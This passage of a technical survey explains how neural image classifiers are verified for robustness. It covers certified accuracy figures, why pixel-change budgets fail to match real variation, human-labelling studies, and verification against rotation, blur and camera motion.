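Proving this involves two copies of the network, one for each image, and the softmax function. The verifier could not handle softmax, so an approximation replaced it. For n classes, the error can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small constant. That is close to zero for two classes but 0.5 for ten, which is large because softmax outputs never exceed 1.

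They tested the method on four networks of up to 50 units that classify people from tables of data, for example as good or bad credit risks. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved global robustness at thresholds above 0.75, even for large changes to the input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) measures a network by the lowest confidence threshold at which it is globally robust.

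The requirement may still be too strict. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% sure of a cat. With a threshold of 80%, this is a violation. But a system that rejects every answer below 80% would never act on the cat answer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the threshold to both images, so only two confident and conflicting answers count as a violation.

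None of the four networks in the study classifies images. The largest has 500 ReLU units and recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. In the tests, each reading could change by 1/200 of its range. At a threshold of 0.9, the study's program proved the new property in about 11 seconds but had neither proved nor disproved the older one after two hours. At 0.6, it found a counterexample to the new property.

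A high threshold κ can also make the property vacuously true, because a network whose confidence never exceeds κ cannot violate it. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs classified with confidence above κ and found them for every network except the one from ACAS Xu.

Even a non-vacuous proof of global robustness does not show that the network's labels are correct, because the property does not use recorded labels. A network that confidently classifies every 7 as a 1 can satisfy it, and so can a network that labels every image "3".

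### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers summarise local robustness over a test set by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. Standard accuracy is the share classified correctly, whether or not they are robust. Researchers can also run an attack program on every image and measure the share that the network still classifies correctly. This share is never lower than certified accuracy, because an attack cannot succeed on an image proved robust, but a stronger attack may reduce it.

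Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for six networks in a benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen. All six went through certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below counts the undecided images as certified, which gives the highest certified accuracy possible with unlimited time.

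| Images and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
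| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still undecided at the time limit. Run one after another, those queries account for about 35 days of computing. Undecided queries also make certified accuracy depend on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network. At 2/255, the ordinary network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network may be more robust because so many of its images are undecided.

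The networks trained for the larger perturbation budget, 8/255, correctly label only about 57% of unaltered photographs, compared with about 84% for those trained for 2/255.

Better results than these are known at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits that setting from a comparison between ReLU networks because methods based on Lipschitz constants have long given the best results there. If a network has Lipschitz constant K, changing each pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most Kε. So if the top score leads all others by more than 2Kε, the label cannot change anywhere in the box, and a single run of the network is enough to establish this. For 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, the paper reports improvements from training a network to imitate another that already withstands attacks, though this requires more computation during training or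 verification.

### What the figure means for a new image

A certified accuracy of 66.04% means that the verifier has verified 6,604 boxes, and the guarantee holds for every image inside them. A new photograph will almost never be in one of these boxes, since even two pictures of the same parked car, taken a moment apart, are likely to differ by more than two steps in some pixel.

For new photographs, the figure is an estimate. The verifier would succeed on about 66% of them if they come from the same source as the test images and the developers did not use the test images to choose the network. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point. An attacker who could change each colour value of a new photograph by up to two steps would therefore be unable to cause a wrong label in roughly two cases out of three. The condition about choosing the network may not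 fully hold, because researchers have compared their methods on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years.

The estimate does not show which photographs are safe. Running the verifier on the box around a new photograph may prove that the network gives the same label throughout the box. But nobody has recorded the right label for that photograph, so the proof shows only that the answer is stable. The first 8/255 network in the table mislabels 42.81% of the test images, and a verifier may be able to prove that some of those wrong answers are stable too.

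## Why limits on pixel changes do not match real-world variation

Two photographs of the same object usually differ because the camera moved or the light or weather changed. A specification should include these changes but exclude any that alter the image's true label. No single limit on pixel changes can do both, because a limit small enough to preserve the label excludes most real changes, while one large enough to include them also allows images of other things.

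### A shift by one pixel

Suppose a 28 × 28 image whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1) moves one pixel to the right. The fifteenth column changes from white to black, and every other pixel stays the same. The largest change to any pixel is 1, so the box around the original includes the shifted image only if ε is at least 1. But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a box with ε = 1 contains every possible 28 × 28 image. A classifier would have to give all of them the same label to be locally robust there.

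A smaller movement needs a proportionally smaller budget. If the image moves by a fraction s of a pixel and software blends neighbouring pixels by linear interpolation, the fifteenth column changes by s. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a shift of about 1/32 of a pixel, and a budget of 2/255 about 1/128. Edges in photographs are often softer than this one. If the brightness rises evenly from black to white over w pixels, a one-pixel shift changes each of them by about 1/w. That shift would stay within 8/255 only if the edge were at least 32 pixels wide, the full width of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

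In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured how slight rotations and shifts changed two photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87. The pictures still look like a dog and a horse, but a network labelled them "cat" and "truck".

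Other ways of measuring pixel changes have the same problem. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes 28 pixels by 1 each, which gives an L0 distance of 28 and an L2 distance of √28, or about 5.3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an MNIST image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. The L0 distance is 20, and the L2 distance is at most √20, or about 4.5. By either measure, turning the 3 into a 5 is a smaller change than shifting the edge.

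### Brightness and noise

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, compared two altered versions of one MNIST digit. The brightened version was at a distance of 17.16 from the original, and a version with random noise was at 16.02. They call both figures L∞ distances without stating the pixel scale, but the noisy version is closer on any scale. The brightened digit should clearly keep its label, but any limit on this distance that allows it also allows the noisy digit, whose correct label is less obvious.

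Brightening an image adds the same amount b to every pixel, so a single number describes the change. The smallest box (a separate range for each pixel) that includes the brightened image lets all 784 pixels change by up to b independently of each other. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore verify networks over a range of brightness or position settings instead of a box.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection about changes of viewpoint. A large enough box of allowed pixel values may well contain every view from a slightly moved camera. But because the box ignores the geometry that ties the pixels of each view together, it also includes so many other images that a verifier can't prove the network robust on all of them.

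### Label changes inside the budget

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network is locally robust, meaning that it outputs label c for every image in the box around a. If the box contains an image x that people would label differently, the proof also implies that the network misclassifies x.

Tramèr and colleagues call x an invariance-based adversarial example because its true label has changed but the network's prediction has not. To create such images automatically, they searched the MNIST training set for the image of another digit that was closest to the original after small rotations and shifts. They then used that image to guide changes to the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

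When pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 0.4 on the change to each pixel still allows large edits. An existing white stroke can fade to 0.6 while the black pixels beside it rise to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of only 0.2. A new stroke of 0.4 on a black background has twice that contrast.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

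| Budget | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The budget of 0.3 is one of the two commonly used for MNIST. At a budget of 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87%. The network gave the original label to 96% of the images altered by a program, but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of them. It agreed with the evaluators on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but its precondition includes images to which the original label no longer applies.

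If the 50 images are typical, a network that agreed with people on every image would have a certified accuracy of at most about 12% at ε = 0.4, because it could not be locally robust at the 88% of images whose label people changed. A higher certified accuracy is therefore a sign of a worse classifier. On the same assumption, at least 75% of all test images are both certified for the network above and have a neighbour in the box that people would label differently.

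Jacobsen and colleagues had already reported, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that networks trained to withstand pixel changes are more prone to this error than ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this at ε = 0.3. On the altered images whose label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time. A network given adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the network to label the altered copies correctly, never agreed with people on these images.

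Such a network still scores well on the test set because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Most pixels are close to black or white, so changes of up to 0.4 barely affect that number, and a network can rely on it throughout the box. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to withstand large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

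### Photographs that people no longer recognise

Sharif and colleagues tested whether pixel changes within commonly used limits can mislead people. They divided 399 participants among three studies, one for each norm. Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels each time. The images a participant saw were all unaltered, all ordinary adversarial examples, or all altered to mislead both people and a network. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

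| Images and distance | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels changed (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 (L∞) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A budget of 0.1 is about three times the customary 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people may be impossible to fool at smaller distances. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network still labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which left 2,629 altered images that fooled it.

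Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled these 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

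Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label about 90% of the attacked test set correctly, assuming they would correctly label every image that the network did. Separately, they extrapolated from many training runs that the accuracy of networks under attack would also level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training.

The human estimate is rough because it relied on only three people, all of them researchers on the study, who also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions. But the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, so a search aimed at people might find label changes in more of the boxes. In either case, invalid images do not explain the low certified accuracy at 8/255, because the verified networks described earlier reach about 35%, far below any ceiling that invalid images would impose.

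### Budgets based on human performance

One remedy is to choose a separate budget for each image, small enough that its label cannot change. Sharif and colleagues consider this but point out that, without an automatic method, a person would have to check every image. This remedy would also fail to cover the shifted edge, which needs a larger budget.

Another remedy is to replace the pixel norm with a better measure of how different two images look. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those 27 because other papers had, so the choice seems to have been largely habit. Structural similarity, a common measure of image quality for which 1 means identical, is an obvious alternative, but it can also misjudge how different images look. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors in a photograph, the similarity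 to the original was 0.95, while adding noise to the photograph gave 0.87. The slightly moved horse scored only 0.36.

Researchers disagree about how well such measures work. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* warns against structural similarity and distances computed by deep networks, based on experiments with people. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), also based on human ratings, recommends image-quality measures as a solid alternative to pixel norms.

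Finding a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the full labelling task, so relying on one would bring back that task's circularity. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance, anyone could build a perfect classifier by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Local robustness, however, requires only a set of altered copies of each image that all keep its label, and this set may leave out most other images of the class.

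Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limits by experiment. They chose eight changes that can cause hazards, including frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, and measured the visual change v on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (no visible information left). The scale comes from visual information fidelity, an image-quality measure that estimates how much of the visible information in the original survives.

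About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the value of v at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, this limit was 0.84. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, it was 0.61. The requirement is then

accuracy on altered images with v ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images.

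They set a second limit for consistency, which is how often the label stays the same after the image is changed. Checking consistency requires no recorded labels. For frost on ImageNet photographs, the limit was 0.91.

These limits cover far larger changes than limits on pixel changes do, but the requirement applies to average performance, so a network may mislabel a particular frosted car as long as it gets enough other images right. Hu and colleagues also check the requirement by sampling altered images, so passing is statistical evidence rather than proof.

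None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test is very strict. In the paper's worked example, ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on the noisy ones. Given the reported sampling error, it could have passed only by scoring about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would be more than 100%. The size of the accuracy drop is more informative than the pass-or-fail result. Accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point on ImageNet photographs and by between 0.8 and 8 points on CIFAR-10.

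### Transfer to weather, blur and new viewpoints

A proof covers only the pixel changes inside the box, but training a network to withstand those changes might also help it handle others, and researchers can measure whether it does. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to withstand L∞ changes still failed on small rotations and shifts.

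*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for networks that were each adversarially trained against one kind of attack. The columns below show three of these networks. The displacement attack, StAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The last row counts an image only if the network withstands every attack in the study.

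| Accuracy under | Trained on L∞ | Trained on L2 | Trained on displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.51% | 90.04% | 83.31% |
| L∞ changes | 58.39% | 7.57% | 1.45% |
| Displacement | 43.49% | 5.27% | 69.81% |
| Elastic distortion | 63.9% | 62.85% | 70.32% |
| JPEG | 65.35% | 67.52% | 49.89% |
| Snow | 83.31% | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| All attacks | 13.2% | 0.51% | 1.04% |

Training on L∞ changes gives some protection against displacement, since the L∞ network withstands it far more often than the L2 network does. But training on displacement gives almost no protection against L∞ changes. The L∞ and L2 networks score almost the same on elastic distortion, although the L∞ network is much more robust to L∞ changes. The snow row provides little evidence about transfer because the snow hardly affects any of the three networks. The tests also use attacks, in which a program searches for a damaging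 version of each change, so the snow images are not samples of real weather.

The evidence on ordinary corruptions is similarly mixed. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compared adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. The proposed method beat the runner-up, ordinary adversarial training, by only 0.57%. Because all the networks were adversarially trained, the comparison does not show how much any of them gained over a network without such training.

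Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of networks with people in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They applied 14 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, ranging from barely visible to so strong that nothing recognisable remained. 7,718 people sorted the images into 16 categories. Four of the 21 networks had been adversarially trained.

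No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of any corruption, and the gap was largest for blur. One of the adversarially trained networks was among the three best on Gaussian noise, and all three were more accurate than people when the noise was very strong. Noise is the corruption most like the changes a pixel box allows, because it alters each pixel separately. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and at a sharp edge it can change their values by far more than 8/255.

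Training on the corruptions themselves helped much more clearly. Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images altered in the same ways as the test images. Its accuracy, averaged over the full range of visual change, rose from 43% to 58% for frost and from 47% to 65% for glass blur. Developers who know which corruptions to expect can therefore train on them directly, instead of relying on the benefits of training with limited pixel changes to carry over.

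Durand and colleagues used formal verification to check networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks against small camera movements. Their method models perspective precisely enough for a proof. They found systematic weaknesses in some of the networks, and practical vulnerabilities in a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible.

### Whether pixel budgets describe real attackers

Adversarial patterns rarely arise by accident, so the usual reason to study them is security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found this reason weak. In the standard setting, the attacker receives a random image and may change it by no more than ε. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

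Real attackers usually have more freedom than a limit on pixel changes allows. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer designs an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and works on every classifier. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind.

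Gilmer and colleagues also complain that results in this field do not last. Stronger attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than reported. Verification addresses this complaint, since a stronger attack cannot overturn a sound proof, but it does not address their complaint about unrealistic attackers.

Defenders of limits on pixel changes can reply that the limits are useful as a test even if no attacker keeps to them. Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security, and accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. Bartoldson and colleagues give one such reason. They describe robustness to imperceptible changes on CIFAR-10 as a simple problem that researchers have studied for years without solving. They argue that if networks fail even on such small pictures, making much larger models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

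This reply depends on the size of the budget, because a reliable classifier is sure to pass the test only if every image in the box keeps its true label. For MNIST at ε = 0.4, the experiments with people suggest that a reliable classifier should fail on most images. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the test seems fair for most images but not all.

The value of meeting a pixel-change limit also depends on how much ordinary accuracy is lost. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but recognises fewer ordinary signs. The networks with certified training for 8/255 are an extreme case of this trade-off, since their standard accuracy is about 57%. By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network labels 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and withstands AutoAttack on 73.71%, though the second figure is not a certified accuracy.

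## Specifying geometric changes and camera motion

Rotating a photograph can change nearly all of its pixel values, but a single number, the angle, determines every change. A specification can therefore limit the angle and let the pixel values follow from it. Let T(a, κ) be the image that results from changing image a by an amount κ, for example by rotating it κ degrees, and let B be the permitted range of κ. The property is then

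for all κ in B, f(T(a, κ)) = c,

where f(x) is the label the network gives to image x and c is the recorded label of a. If B runs from 0° to 5°, the precondition selects a thin curve of images through pixel space, whereas a box extends in all 784 directions. Engineers can also judge whether 5° is a sensible limit for their camera, which is much harder to do for a pixel budget.

### From an angle to a pixel value

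A program that rotates an image works backwards. For each position (u, v) in the new image, it applies the inverse transformation to find the point in the original that ends up there. This point usually falls between four pixels, so the program mixes their values by bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction s of the way across and t of the way up the square between the four pixels, the new value is

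(1 − s)(1 − t)p₀₀ + s(1 − t)p₁₀ + (1 − s)t p₀₁ + st p₁₁,

where p₀₀ to p₁₁ are the values at the corners. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, also allow for contrast and brightness by multiplying the result by one number and adding another.

For a known image, the value of each new pixel is a function G(κ) of κ alone. For example, a pixel 10 pixels from the centre of rotation takes its value from a point that moves about 0.87 pixels as the angle goes from 0° to 5°. If that point crosses a sharp edge, G can change by most of the range from black to white. G is smooth except where the point enters a new square of neighbouring pixels, where its graph can have a corner.

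### Enclosing the pixel values

G contains sines, cosines and products, while verifiers mostly work with linear constraints on the input. Researchers therefore replace the exact set of images with a larger set that is easier to describe. The simplest such set bounds each pixel by its lowest and highest values over the whole range of κ. The precondition is then a box again, but with a different width for each pixel.

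The box does not capture how pixel values depend on each other. Suppose one pixel has the value κ and another has the value 1 − κ, where κ ranges from 0 to 1. The two values always add up to 1, but the box lets each of them take any value from 0 to 1, so it includes images in which both pixels are black and images in which both are white.

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) kept the connection between the pixel values by bounding each one between two linear functions of κ. Their program, DeepG, handles combinations of changes such as rotation and scaling. In the two-pixel example, the linear bounds can match the values exactly, so the sum stays at 1.

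A single straight line gives a looser bound when a pixel value rises and then falls. If a thin white line passes over a pixel, the value may climb from 0 to 1 at κ = 0.5 and then return to 0. Any straight line that stays above this peak has an average height of at least 1, so it is no tighter on average than the constant 1. Batten and colleagues use several lines for each of the upper and lower bounds. The two lines 2κ and 2 − 2κ follow the peak exactly, which halves the area between the bounds.

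The lower bound in this example is still 0 everywhere, so the enclosure includes a black pixel at κ = 0.5, where the true value is white. Adding more lines cannot remove it. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes it, because the value changes along a straight line in each half, but the verifier must then run once for each half.

### Making the bounds sound

To find a lower line, the program computes G at sampled angles and chooses the line that stays below all these values and is closest to them on average. G may still dip below the line between samples. Let J(κ) be the height of the line minus G(κ), so J is positive wherever the line is too high. A sound bound requires an upper limit on J over the whole range.

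Lipschitz optimisation provides this limit by using a number L that J's rate of change never exceeds. In the version used by Durand and colleagues, whose work on camera movement extends this method, the limit between two angles κ₁ and κ₂ is

J(κ) ≤ (J(κ₁) + J(κ₂))/2 + L(κ₂ − κ₁)/2.

Suppose J is −0.01 at every angle the program tries, and L is 0.1 per degree. The limit on J is then 0.04 over an interval of 1° and 0.0025 over a quarter of a degree. The program keeps splitting intervals until no limit is more than a chosen tolerance above the largest violation found so far, or above zero if it has found none. It then lowers the line by that value plus the tolerance. For an upper line, the program follows the same steps in the other direction.

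The guarantee holds only if L is large enough. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected code for this method that had omitted the slope of the bounding line from L. If L is too small, the search can stop before it finds the worst violation, and the resulting bound may be unsound.

The tolerance also loosens the enclosure. Durand and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.01 for their benchmark tests, so even when the camera hardly moves, the enclosure allows every pixel to vary independently by about 0.01. That is more than 2/255 (about 0.008), the smaller of the two commonly used perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10.

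### Results for rotation and shearing

If a verifier proves that every image in the enclosure gets the label c, the proof covers every real rotation in B. A counterexample is less conclusive, because it may lie in the enclosure without being a rotated image. Batten and colleagues tested a small MNIST network on 50 images with shearing, which slants a picture. With one line on each side, the verifier proved the property for 20% of the images and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines, the figures were 26% and 74%. Since both enclosures contain all the real sheared images, the counterexamples for at least three images were not real sheared images. Engineers can confirm a failure by finding a setting that produces a wrong label, which takes one run of the network per setting tried.

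The extra lines made a larger difference on a convolutional network. The share of images verified rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of 10° and from 0% to 32% for small translations.

Batten and colleagues also compared their method with DeepG's published results:

| Images and changes | DeepG | One line per side | Several lines per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° of rotation | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
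| CIFAR-10, 2° of rotation and 2% of shearing | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

DeepG also uses one line per side, so most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from a more exact verifier and from additional limits on the pixel values. Extra lines added only one percentage point there, probably because the tests split the range into four parts. For the MNIST result, the verifier split the 30° into ten parts of 3°. Over such small parts, most pixel values change almost linearly, so a single line is nearly as good as two.

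### Blur

Blur needs no enclosure of this kind. Each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of pixels in the original image, with the weights given by a grid called a kernel. Since the original image is known, the blurred image depends linearly on the weights. Engineers can therefore add a linear layer in front of the network to compute the blurred image from the weights. The verifier then receives an ordinary query with one interval per weight.

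*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) verified classifiers of traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs against blur, haze and changes in contrast. Later methods often used a single number z for the strength of a blur. For horizontal motion blur over three pixels, the weights are z/3, 1 − 2z/3 and z/3, so z = 0 leaves the image unchanged and z = 1 blurs it fully. This covers only one direction of movement, and all the weights have to change together.

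Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, let each weight vary separately and added independent noise to every pixel. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. These are the results of the verifier α,β-CROWN for 300 queries about horizontal motion blur, with a limit of 30 seconds per query:

| Permitted changes | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
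|---|---|---|---|
| Blur with fixed proportions | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Blur with separate weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Separate weights, plus noise of up to 0.04 per pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that seem robust to one kind of distortion are much more vulnerable to a combination. Some of the drop must come from the noise, since 0.04 is more than the usual 8/255.

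Letting kernel weights vary separately can also allow images that are not blurred photographs. To cover motion blur in any direction from 0° to 45°, Duong and colleagues let 11 weights in a 5 × 5 kernel range from 0 to 1/5. The weights of a real blur add up to 1, which preserves overall brightness, but these can total as much as 2.2, so a counterexample may be far too bright. Duong and colleagues report that their counterexamples generally stay close to the originals, with a structural similarity of about 0.8.

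The same ranges also leave out some real blurs, such as a light blur with a centre weight of 0.9. Duong and colleagues prove that separate weights can reproduce every blur with fixed proportions, but the proof does not account for the limits on the weights. A verifier could therefore prove the property without covering every blur that "motion blur from 0° to 45°" suggests.

### A moving camera

Rotating or shearing a picture does not reproduce what happens when a camera turns to the side, because perspective also changes. Durand and colleagues handle this with homographies. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. For two views from the same camera, it is the 3 × 3 matrix

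H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the centre of the image, both in pixels. R describes how the camera turned and t how it moved. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the surface's distance from the first camera position. From right to left, K⁻¹ converts a pixel into a viewing direction, the bracket accounts for the camera's motion, and K converts the result back into a pixel. Multiplying H by (u, v, 1) gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third produces the perspective and gives the new position.

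Yaw, a turn to the left or right, is the main example. Let F be the focal length, (x_c, y_c) the centre of the image and ψ the yaw angle. The pixel at (u, v) in the new view takes its value from this point in the original:

u₀ = x_c + F · [F sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ] / [F cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ]

v₀ = y_c + F · (v − y_c) / [F cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ]

Suppose F is 100 pixels and the camera turns by 5°. For the pixel at the centre of the image, the source point is 8.7 pixels to the right. For a pixel 50 pixels to the right of the centre, the source point is 11.4 pixels further right and 5% further from the horizontal centre line than the pixel itself, so the picture stretches unevenly as well as shifting.

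As for a rotation, the remaining steps are to interpolate, enclose the values between lines, and pass the lines to a verifier. Here, however, the denominator can reach zero, where the formula jumps and no valid L exists. Durand and colleagues found that this happens only at angles between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they test.

Their program was also faster than their reimplementation of the earlier method by Batten and colleagues on ordinary rotations, which both methods can handle. For a range of 5°, it took an average of 99 seconds to compute the bounds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 910 seconds for the reimplementation.

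### What the camera model assumes

The formula for a moving camera applies only to a flat scene. If a post stands in front of a wall, moving the camera shifts the post against the wall and uncovers part of the wall that was hidden. Durand and colleagues therefore assume no such parallax and that nothing blocks the view of the surface. They also assume that the lens is known, so software can remove its distortion first.

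If the camera only turns about its own centre, the scene does not have to be flat. All the light still arrives at the same point, so nearby objects do not shift against distant ones. The yaw formula therefore contains neither n nor d.

Turning the camera also brings into view parts of the scene outside the original photograph. These pixels have to be made up, and the rule for filling them in becomes part of the specification. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues proved 34% of images robust when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they mirrored the edge of the picture. Neither rule reproduces what a real camera would have recorded, so the proof applies to images with invented edges.

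### Results on the competition networks

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks on 100 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. In the table, roll is a turn around the line of sight and pitch is a tilt up or down.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
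| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

In this model, roll and sideways movement are exactly a rotation and a shear of the picture, respectively. Durand and colleagues suggest that the networks handle these movements better because developers often include rotations and shears in the training images.

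The figures in metres and degrees are more useful for comparing movements and networks than as evidence about cameras. An MNIST digit has no camera, so the researchers had to choose a focal length for it. For movements in metres, the model treats the picture as a view of the ground from a level camera, and the effect depends on the distance moved relative to the camera's height. One metre therefore has no fixed meaning for a handwritten 7 or a photograph of a frog.

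A low percentage also doesn't show that a network fails, because the verifier may run out of time. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved 6% of the images robust to yaw but timed out on another 50%. In the traffic-sign tests, 178 queries timed out. But there is separate evidence that the traffic-sign networks are fragile. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, no tool proved any of the 45 properties in the traffic-sign benchmark, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

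On MNIST, the share of images that the verifier proved robust fell from 76% for yaw of up to 1° to 57% for up to 3°, 25% for up to 5° and 0% for up to 10°. A wider range includes more images that the network may actually mislabel, but it also makes the enclosure looser, and these figures do not separate the two effects. Verifying the 5° range in five parts would show how much of the drop comes from the enclosure.

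### A runway classifier

The most realistic of these tests concerns a network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. Durand and colleagues trained it on pictures of landing approaches, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible. The network labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly. Of the correctly classified images they tried to verify, they could prove only 16% robust to movements of 10 cm and 1% robust to rotations of 1°.

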